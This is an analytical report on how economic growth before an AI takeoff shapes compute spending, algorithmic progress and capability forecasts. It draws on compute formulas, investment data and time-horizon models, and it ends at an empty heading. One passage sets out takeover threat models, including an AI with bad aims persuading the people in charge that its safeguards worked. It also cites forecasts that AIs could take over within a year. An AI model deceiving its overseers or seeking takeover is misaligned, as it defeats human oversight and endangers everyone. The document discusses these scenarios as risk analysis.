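# How economic growth before an AI takeoff could change what advanced AI systems can do

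## What the question is and the ideas it needs

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI or expanding the economy. Before a takeoff, people still do most of that work, and money limits how much they can do because chips, electricity and salaries must be paid for out of what the economy produces. Economic growth before a takeoff could therefore affect when it begins and what AI systems exist at that point. People who worry about advanced AI have argued about this since 2013, when they debated whether slower growth would leave more time to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group, includes the more general question of how speeding up development affects existential risk among its "crucial questions" for people trying to improve the long-run future.

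### What a takeoff is

The idea of an AI takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does a larger part of the next round. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. If progress speeds up this gradually, a takeoff has no obvious starting point.

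People also disagree about whether the loop would run away. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) found mathematically that growth approaches infinity at a finite date only if the time taken by each pass around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth can still outpace any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of the whole idea of AI rapidly improving itself.

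Writers also disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), it runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson starts earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and stops at AI that could automate all of them, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do their scientists' thinking. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which is quoted by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval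 before it first doubles in a single year. The choice of definition affects which economic growth counts as happening before takeoff.

A takeoff also depends on the conditions at its start. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that lasts months must run mostly on chips that already exist. In Davidson's model, takeoffs shorter than a year depend heavily on developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training. The number of serious competitors at the start could matter as much. Cotra points out that if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

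The period before a takeoff may be nearly over. Olson (2026) reported in September, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, that pioneers of the field think the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion". If they are right about the timing, a change in the long-run growth rate has little time to have an effect, and the investment companies have already made matters much more.

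### Which way the cause runs, and what "growth" means

This report is about how economic growth before an AI takeoff could affect what AI can do. It covers AI's own contribution to output only where that contribution, or the hope of it, draws more investment into AI before a takeoff. Most writing about AI and growth is about the opposite effect, of AI on the economy. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect an explosion in what AI can do.

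Kokotajlo (2020) gives a reason to doubt that growth has much effect on AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that an acceleration of world output would be an effect of AI progress and very unlikely to be a cause of it, since nothing else (he mentions space mining, fusion power and 3D printing) looks able to speed up the world economy within twenty years. He compares forecasting AI from output trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from temperature trends. This seems right about acceleration, but the argument does not address ordinary differences in growth, such as between a world that grows at 1% a year and one that grows at 3%, or between an investment boom and a slump.

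Even those ordinary differences mix up the size of the economy, its growth rate, the amount invested in AI and the price of computing. Faster growth makes an economy larger only over time. After twenty years at 3% annual growth, an economy is 48% larger than it would have been at 1%. Investment in AI can rise without any growth if investors move money from something else, and computing can get cheaper during a recession. An argument that holds for one of these can easily fail for another, so it helps to see where each one matters.

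### From output to capability

Compute, in this field, means computing power, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in the chips that perform them. The amount that the world buys for AI in a year is a product:

AI compute bought = output × investment share × operations per dollar

Output is what the economy produces in a given year. The investment share is the fraction of output spent on computing power for AI. Operations per dollar is how much arithmetic a dollar buys, which rises as chips improve. A larger economy has higher output, and a faster growth rate raises output gradually. Shifting more money to AI raises the investment share, and cheaper computing raises operations per dollar.

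The same arithmetic works for a single AI model if the share covers only the money spent on training it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting model from a group that tracks AI trends, put world output in 2023 at $117 trillion and the cost of that year's largest training run at $61 million, about one two-millionth of that output. At 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the run's training compute comes to roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

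Over short periods, spending on large training runs grows mainly because it takes a rising share of world output. Epoch AI assumed that world output grows about 1.9% a year, while spending on these runs grew by somewhere between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022. Spending cannot grow faster than output forever, so the model caps the share of world output that one training run can absorb, with a central range for the cap of 0.0137% to 1.46%. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines had a similar limit of about 1% of the largest country's GDP. The size of the economy has little effect on the spending trend until spending reaches the cap, after which it can grow only as fast as output.

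Why should compute buy capability? The evidence is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the size of a run to the error of the resulting model, usually its error in predicting text. Epoch AI uses the one that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022:

$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is the part of the error that no amount of scale removes, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The central estimates of the exponents are 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, so ten times as many parameters cuts the second term to slightly less than half, and ten times as much text cuts the third term to slightly more than half. Training compute rises with the product of $N$ and $D$. Improvement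 is therefore predictable, but each further reduction in error takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. The law covers only prediction error, so it can't be used to work out when a model becomes able to run a company or design a virus.

Better methods do part of the job that money would otherwise have to do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual way of counting this. If a new method lets a model reach the old level of capability with a third of the compute, developers who keep the old budget have in effect tripled it. Hence the second formula:

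effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

Effective compute is a rough measure of capability. For example, Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at Cotra's forecast, gives Epoch AI's figures for annual growth as 3.6-fold from training compute and 3.0-fold from better methods. Together, these make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year, though estimates of the contribution from methods vary widely.

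The terms are not independent, even though multiplying them makes them look that way. In Davidson's model, spending on research drives both chip improvement and algorithmic progress, so a richer world, or one more enthusiastic about AI, raises several terms at once. Epoch AI also notes that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Where that holds, part of the algorithmic gain comes from having bought more chips.

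### Three outcomes that growth could change

Growth might change when AI reaches a given capability, or how capable AI is by a given date. Both can be read from the same rising curve of capability over time, but which one matters depends on the concern. Someone who needs ten more years to finish a piece of safety research cares about the date, while someone planning for a particular election or war wants to know what AI will be able to do by then.

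How much economic growth changes the date at which AI reaches a given level depends mostly on how fast other factors are raising effective compute. Suppose two worlds differ only in that one has 48% more output, the gap that results from twenty years of 3% rather than 1% growth in the example above. With the same investment share and chip prices, the formulas imply that the richer world trains its models with 48% more compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year in both worlds, the poorer one reaches any given level only about two months later, despite twenty years of slower growth. If the investment share has hit its ceiling and better methods have become hard to find, so that effective compute grows by only 30% a year, the delay is a year and a half.

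The number and kind of systems present at takeoff can change while both of those stay fixed. The same stock of chips could train one enormous model or several different ones, and one government project or five rival companies could control it. Kokotajlo describes a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thought costs $10,000. It could advise a head of state but could not replace many workers. If computing were cheap, there would be millions of copies of the same mind. His list of what matters in the run-up to a takeoff includes factors other than dates, such as whether the AIs are diverse, whether many projects share in the progress, and whether smaller failures come early enough to learn from.

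Takeoffs also vary in speed, and one that starts earlier can be slower. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers the case for an early start followed by a slow, continuous takeoff. This case assumes that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, because during a takeoff researchers could do safety experiments on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them.

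### Why GDP figures cannot date a takeoff

Kokotajlo's essay mainly argues against treating "before takeoff" as "before output accelerates". He holds that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, is what matters for risk. Some set of AI capabilities will bring about that point after some delay, and some set will also make the world economy accelerate, again after a delay. There is no reason for the two events to coincide unless the sets are closely related and the delays are similar, and he thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects them to coincide.

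He then describes ways the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. New capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might steer a political faction, but speeding up the whole economy probably takes new products, new factories and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Conquest can also be faster than industrial growth; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And an AI with bad aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the people in charge that its safeguards had worked. In another version, rival powers keep their best AI off the market, so its effects never show up in the output figures.

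Kokotajlo also offers a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. This is the weakest part of the essay. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Britain's population had been growing at 0.14% a year. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while conventional estimates are nearer 50-fold. So growth in the leading country was already abnormal by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

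*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests that AI could grow steadily yet barely register in GDP until it was close to transforming the economy. A comment on the post objects with a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human work and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI has grown from almost nothing to match human output, so total output has already roughly doubled, and the change has been visible in GDP for years. This result depends on the growth rate. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Over the previous four years, total output has risen by only about an eighth on top of ordinary growth, which could be mistaken for a strong business cycle.

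Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return might come years after output accelerates. In a later review of the essay, he reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than older technologies. Christiano's more recent forecasts are hard to reconcile with that view. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. World output has not come near to doubling in four years, so a takeover on that schedule would come before the four-year doubling that his own definition of a slow takeoff requires.

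AI companies are a better place to look for the end of the "before" period. Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, in what AI could do, from an impact takeoff, in what it actually changes. If AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, he expects the capabilities takeoff to last about three years and AI to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because firms adopt new technology slowly and workers resist it. He expects much shorter delays in AI research, where developers use their own AI. AI's share of that research could therefore rise substantially while national accounts still look normal.

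## How the size of the economy sets the budget for computing

In the formula for AI compute, a 1% rise in output has the same effect as a 1% rise in the investment share. In recent years, though, the share has risen many times over while output has grown by a few per cent a year. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. At that share, an extra 1% of US output would add about $8 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their capital spending plans for 2026 by roughly ten times that amount during the year, from at least $640 billion in January to $720 to $740 billion by October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

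Epoch AI's chip sales figures make it possible to separate the three terms of the compute formula. Quarterly spending on AI chips, in constant dollars, rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose about fortyfold, or a little over five doublings. Better chips account for 1.3 of those doublings. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, its growth accounts for about a tenth of one doubling. The rest, almost four doublings, came from buyers spending a larger share of output on chips.

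### How large the share is now

The share depends on what one counts. Companies were building data centres before the AI boom, and Furman estimates that spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend had reached 1.3% of US GDP by the third quarter of 2026, about half of the 2.5% total. Worldwide, the International Monetary Fund thinks private investment in AI may exceed $2 trillion in 2026, according to the Chinese news site 央广网, in *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元 成为增长重要驱动力* (2026). That is somewhat under 2% of world output, but it includes AI investment beyond computing. Chips alone came to about 0.2% of world output at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's sales figures.

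The share rose without a general investment boom. Furman finds that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Construction spending on factories, offices and warehouses also fell over the past year. These figures show that AI's budget could grow very quickly while most other kinds of investment shrank, but they do not prove that data centres displaced the other projects.

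Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that US investment in AI data centres and their power supply will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, about $10.3 trillion in all. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than the American booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications, but it is less than one and a half times the 2.5% that Furman measures today. By contrast, capital spending by five large technology companies rose about eightfold in six years, from $97 billion in 2020 to a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's and Furman's estimates do not cover exactly the same things, and the projection could turn out far too low. But if it is about right, most of the rise in the share of US GDP invested in AI has already happened, and the budget for computing will soon depend mainly on output and the price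 of chips.

### How much time a richer economy gains

The earlier comparison of two worlds that differ only in output can be turned into a general rule. The poorer world reaches the richer one's present level of compute after

$\text{lead} = T \times \log_2 r$

where $T$ is the time that compute takes to double and $r$ is the ratio of the two outputs.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (90% confidence interval of six to eight months). The estimate is based on chip sales, so it includes some chips that owners had not yet installed. At this pace, an economy that is 1% richer is about three days ahead in computing capacity. An economy that grows at 4% instead of 1% for twenty years ends up about 1.8 times as large, which puts it about six months ahead.

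Growth has slowed since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time is now nine months, so the three days become four and the six months become nearly eight. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

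The leads are short partly because most of the stock is new. When the stock of chips more than triples in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. If a country was rich ten years ago but is not rich now, its past wealth has left it with very few of today's AI chips.

If the investment share instead stops rising, compute purchases can grow only as fast as output and chip price-performance (computing performance per dollar) combined. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has risen about 49% a year since 2023, in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If output in both worlds grows by 2% a year from now on, their compute purchases grow by about 52% a year and double every 20 months. The 1.8-fold gap then equals about 17 months of growth, or 13 to 21 months across Epoch AI's interval.

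Even this depends on chips continuing to improve quickly, and they improve in bursts. Price-performance rose only 6% a year between 2023 and the middle of 2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table shows how much longer the leads become if improvement stays slow or stops.

| How compute grows | Lead of an economy 1% richer | Lead of an economy 1.8 times as large |
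|---|---|---|
| Share rising, doubling every 7 months | 3 days | 6 months |
| Share rising, doubling every 9 months | 4 days | 8 months |
| Share fixed, price-performance up 49% a year | 9 days | 17 months |
| Share fixed, price-performance up 6% a year | 6 to 7 weeks | 7½ years |
| Share fixed, price-performance flat | 6 months | 30 years |

For chip budgets, then, the growth rate should matter much more to people who expect the investment boom to level off well before takeoff than to those who expect takeoff within a few years.

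The leads in capability are shorter than this because methods also improve. Using the earlier figure of a threefold yearly gain from methods, the six-month lead shrinks to about three months of progress in effective compute, and the 17-month lead shrinks to less than five months.

The example also assumes that the share doesn't depend on growth. A slow-growing economy might put a larger share of its savings into AI because few other investments pay well, or a smaller share because people have less to spare. The example further assumes that chip factories can fill the extra orders, though this may take them years.

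### What the example leaves out about chip research

The largest omission is that a richer world can also pay more engineers to improve chips. Over twenty years, this could matter more than the direct effect of growth on the computing budget.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings in between, so each took about 15% more research than the one before. Economic growth helped pay for this increase. A stagnant economy could have multiplied its chip researchers by 18 only by taking them away from other work.

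Still, 15% more work for each doubling is a small increase compared with most research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use estimates from Bloom's team and find that returns to research have diminished much less in computing hardware than in other sectors. In their model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

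By a rough calculation, leaving out growth's effect on chip research greatly understates the richer world's lead. If chip research follows the historical trend but also scales with output, then after twenty years the world growing at 4% has accumulated about a third more of it than the world growing at 1%. If each doubling of chip performance per dollar takes 15% more research than the last, that extra third makes the richer world's chips about four times as good per dollar. Together with its larger budget, this gives it more than seven times the compute. Its lead grows from six months to about 20 months if compute doubles every seven months, and from 17 months to nearly five years if the investment share is fixed.

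This estimate is probably too high. Researchers working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a third more research produces less than a third more progress. Moore's law also describes transistor density, which is only one of the things that make a chip good value. More importantly, chip research no longer depends mainly on the general economy. AI companies now buy so many chips that their spending pays for much of the research, so a poorer world with the same enthusiasm for AI might not fall so far behind. But even if the true effect is half as large, it outweighs the few months' difference that the budget alone makes when compute is doubling every seven months.

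The calculation applies to the world, not to single countries. A slow-growing country can still buy chips designed in a fast-growing one, unless someone stops the sale. Its own growth then affects its budget, while the quality of the chips depends on research everywhere.

### How forecasters treated the share

Before much of this spending took place, forecasters had to guess how the investment share would change. In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years after that. On these assumptions, a run would reach her ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP around 2040, and general economic growth would have almost no effect on AI budgets until then.

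In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending on AI depends on what AI can do. Investment grows faster once AI is useful enough for investors and governments to notice. The share of the economy spent on AI has a ceiling, but when spending reaches it depends on AI progress. Economic growth can therefore have a small indirect effect on spending, because a richer world builds useful AI slightly sooner, which brings the surge in investment forward.

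Spending has since risen much faster than Cotra's two-year doubling, though the available figures are for whole companies, not single training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Cotra's limit for a single run, 1% of US GDP, is about $340 billion, so Anthropic's whole computing bill is only about an eighth of that. But the bill is growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would pass 1% of US GDP in about a year and a half. Growth this fast can hardly last, and a single training run accounts for only part of the bill, but the point at which general economic growth starts to limit AI budgets now looks less than two decades away.

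Davidson's assumption that money follows usefulness fits events better than a fixed doubling time does. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Economists at the US Federal Reserve attribute the surge in data-centre investment to both current and expected demand. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI companies' revenues are growing very fast but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Investors are therefore paying largely for the usefulness they expect from AI, not only for its usefulness today. As a result, the share can far exceed any effect that AI has had on output, and it could fall if expectations changed.

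### When AI pays for its own computing

Growth before a takeoff could also come from AI itself, if AI raises output and the extra output pays for more AI. Epoch AI built a model of this loop, which it described in *GATE* (2025). The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous; "endogenous" means that investment and technology develop inside the model instead of following a path that the user sets. The loop goes like this:

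1. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The money for AI buys chips, chip factories and data centres, and it also pays for research on hardware and software.
2. This spending adds to the stock of effective compute. Very rapid expansion costs extra, and users of the model can also set limits on how efficient hardware can become.
3. The compute automates work. More training compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more compute for running AI adds digital workers to the tasks it can already do.
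4. People, AI and capital produce output together. Human workers can move to tasks that AI cannot yet do, but those tasks still hold back the total because each kind of work is a poor substitute for the others.
5. The planner has more output to divide, and can put more of it into AI. The prospect of automating the remaining tasks makes this worthwhile even before output has risen much.

The loop is very strong in the model from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), where growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. The planner's best choice in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is more than 60 times what the five technology companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's figures spent in total that year, and about twelve times the IMF's figure for private AI investment worldwide in 2026.

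The $25 trillion figure reflects how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of that value. If a huge investment now brought full automation forward by even a year or two, the gain could cover the cost. The planner also knows what the investment will achieve and counts every benefit to society as its own.

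The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. To get more plausible results, they assumed that developers overlook most of the wider benefits of their research and that investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, but optimal investment fell only to about 15% of world output. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm that AI might do. That conclusion seems weak, because a model that is wrong by a factor of 60 about how much investors actually invest may also be wrong about how much they should. Some of the likely reasons for the gap, such as the time it takes to build chip factories and the difficulty of borrowing on such a scale, are obstacles that better-informed investors would still face.

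To keep GATE simple, Epoch AI left out productivity growth that does not come from AI. The model therefore cannot be used to compare a world in which other technologies raise output by 1% a year with one in which they raise it by 4%. It can still show how strongly AI's own contribution might feed back into AI investment once AI can do a large part of human work.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach an even lower threshold with a simpler model. If AI automates tasks evenly across all sectors, automating 13% of them is enough for explosive growth, and 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. But their model leaves out the bottlenecks in the fourth step of GATE's loop, though they think such bottlenecks are important. They also note that explosive growth near the threshold could take many decades to become dramatic. So neither model reliably predicts when AI would begin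 to pay for its own expansion.

The loop appears to have contributed little so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment stayed on its old trend. He estimated that the building boom alone had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The estimate rises to about 0.6% if it includes the extra spending by households made richer by the accompanying rise in share prices.

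Imports explain most of the gap between the size of the boom and its effect. Companies spent 1.3% of GDP above trend, but about 1% of GDP went on imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it. The US economy was also near full employment, so part of the extra demand led to higher interest rates, which held back housing and other investment. The effect of data-centre spending on output by the end of 2028 is about 0.45% if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, and about 0.7% if it keeps rising by 0.5% of GDP a year.

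These figures cover only the demand that the boom created. Furman excludes productivity gains from AI, which he believes have begun but are still small and debatable. Carollo and colleagues also judge AI's effects on productivity to be small so far. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its equations are based on data from calm periods. The IMF has a higher estimate, that AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to US growth in 2025 alone.

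Even a much larger estimate would leave the loop very weak at present. With the investment share fixed, an extra 0.6% of US output pays for about $5 billion more data-centre spending a year, on top of the existing $840 billion. A 0.6% gain in world output would put the world about two days ahead in compute. In GATE, the loop depends on AI doing people's work, but so far the boom has raised output mostly through data-centre construction and spending by people whose shares have risen. Rising share prices probably do more for AI budgets by making it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, which increases the investment share even without economic growth.

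## How money turns into capability

Extra chips affect a takeoff only if they make AI systems more capable. A developer can use them for larger training runs or for experiments that test ideas for better models. The computing power used in these experiments, known as experiment compute, helps developers find better methods. But they might have found some of those methods at about the same time on a smaller budget, and the more often that happens, the less a richer economy gains from spending more on experiments.

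### A model in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how compute supports both larger training runs and research into better algorithms. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, introduced the measure for software tasks and found that the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

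The model has two equations. One turns effective compute into time horizon:

$Y = F(AC)$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the gain from better methods, so $AC$ is effective compute. $F$ can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how methods improve:

$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$

$E$ is experiment compute. A higher $\lambda$ means extra experiments help more, and a higher $\beta$ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve. The equation omits researchers because the model assumes compute is the only bottleneck.

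The main result follows in four steps, where $g$ stands for a growth rate:

1. The time horizon grows as fast as effective compute does, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, which is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. So $g_Y = \gamma (g_C + g_A)$.
2. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda} / A^{\beta}$. If methods lag behind experiment compute, this ratio rises and they speed up; if they run ahead, it falls and they slow down. They settle at $g_A = (\lambda/\beta) g_E$. With compute growing as fast as it has been, any gap from this rate halves within months.
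3. If a company splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate $g$, and $g_Y = \gamma (1 + \lambda/\beta) g$.
4. Compute and time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so $\gamma$ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, and halving one halves the other.

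Halving growth here means doubling the doubling time. Compute that used to quadruple every year would only double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95. With these values, ten times the training compute would lengthen the time horizon 2.8-fold if methods stayed the same. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would lengthen it nearly eightfold once methods had fully improved in response. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, almost half of that gain would come from better methods.

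Leaving researchers out of the model changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the second equation, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute, so hiring had contributed little to the growth in time horizons. Leaving out researchers matters much more if AI systems can do their work. The model explicitly excludes a takeoff in which AI improves itself without more chips.

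### The evidence for the model and its forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\gamma$ is constant. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. Qwen's time horizons were inferred from scores on other tests, while Llama's came from METR's tasks, which were run less carefully than usual.

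A single slope for all model families and tests explained most of the variation that compute could account for, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest ones. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

This is decent evidence about $F$, but it does not test the claim that experiments drive better methods. That claim depends on the second equation, and the historical record can't confirm it because compute, staff and investment all rose together from 2019 to 2025. The two curves would have looked much the same if ideas had arrived at a steady rate regardless of budget.

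Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, which roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. They forecast that AI will be able to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

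Whitfill and colleagues found that if the flattening in the test data is real, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

By early 2026 the forecast already looked too slow. In January, Thomas Kwa noted for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original time-horizon paper was published. At the old pace, they would have grown 2.4-fold in that time, and sixfold growth would have taken about 18 months.

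More chips do not seem to explain why time horizons began growing faster, because growth in the computing power sold worldwide each quarter had slowed since 2023. Those sales are only a rough guide to the research compute of a few leading companies, but the model could explain the change only if growth in those companies' compute had sped up about as much as growth in time horizons.

A change in training methods better explains the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show strong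 evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

In the model's terms, $A$ jumped by more than expected from the growth in experiments. A single jump brings every later milestone forward but doesn't necessarily change how compute relates to progress afterwards. It can still change the forecast a lot. If time horizons keep growing twice as fast as the old trend, one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in about 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection. The four-year delay then disappears for these tasks, though much longer tasks would still be delayed.

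The forecast is becoming difficult to check against newer models. Kwa warned that people overstate the precision of time-horizon measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### How fast methods improve

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods on capability from that of training compute. They first put the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. Then they measured how much capability rose with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the methods and data were the same. They credited better methods with any progress at the frontier that this relationship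 did not explain.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. About 0.3 of those units would have come even if training compute had stayed fixed. Equivalently, the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The range around that estimate runs from no gain to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the Llama generations. The first two imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues do not know why. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

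These figures show that rapid progress in methods is compatible with a model in which compute drives progress. Ho's team measured the contribution of better methods with training compute held fixed, but did not ask whether those methods would have appeared without a growing budget for experiments. A sixfold yearly gain could come from ideas that would have been found anyway, or from a research programme that cost billions of dollars.

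Progress in "methods" also includes better data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public designs and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year, which is well below the estimates from frontier models. The experiment covers only public methods, small models and the first stage of training, so it probably misses a lot of the progress.

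Patel and Han think the figure for designs understates their importance. Much of the work on designs has gone into making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable and within memory limits. Such work would be worth little to a developer who could not afford a large run.

Outside estimates are also hard to interpret because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues assume that a new method helps equally at every scale, and say they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect of scale hardly distorts AI companies' internal estimates, because the companies probably measure progress every few months. Estimates that span several years are more likely to be distorted.

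### What the companies' own figures add

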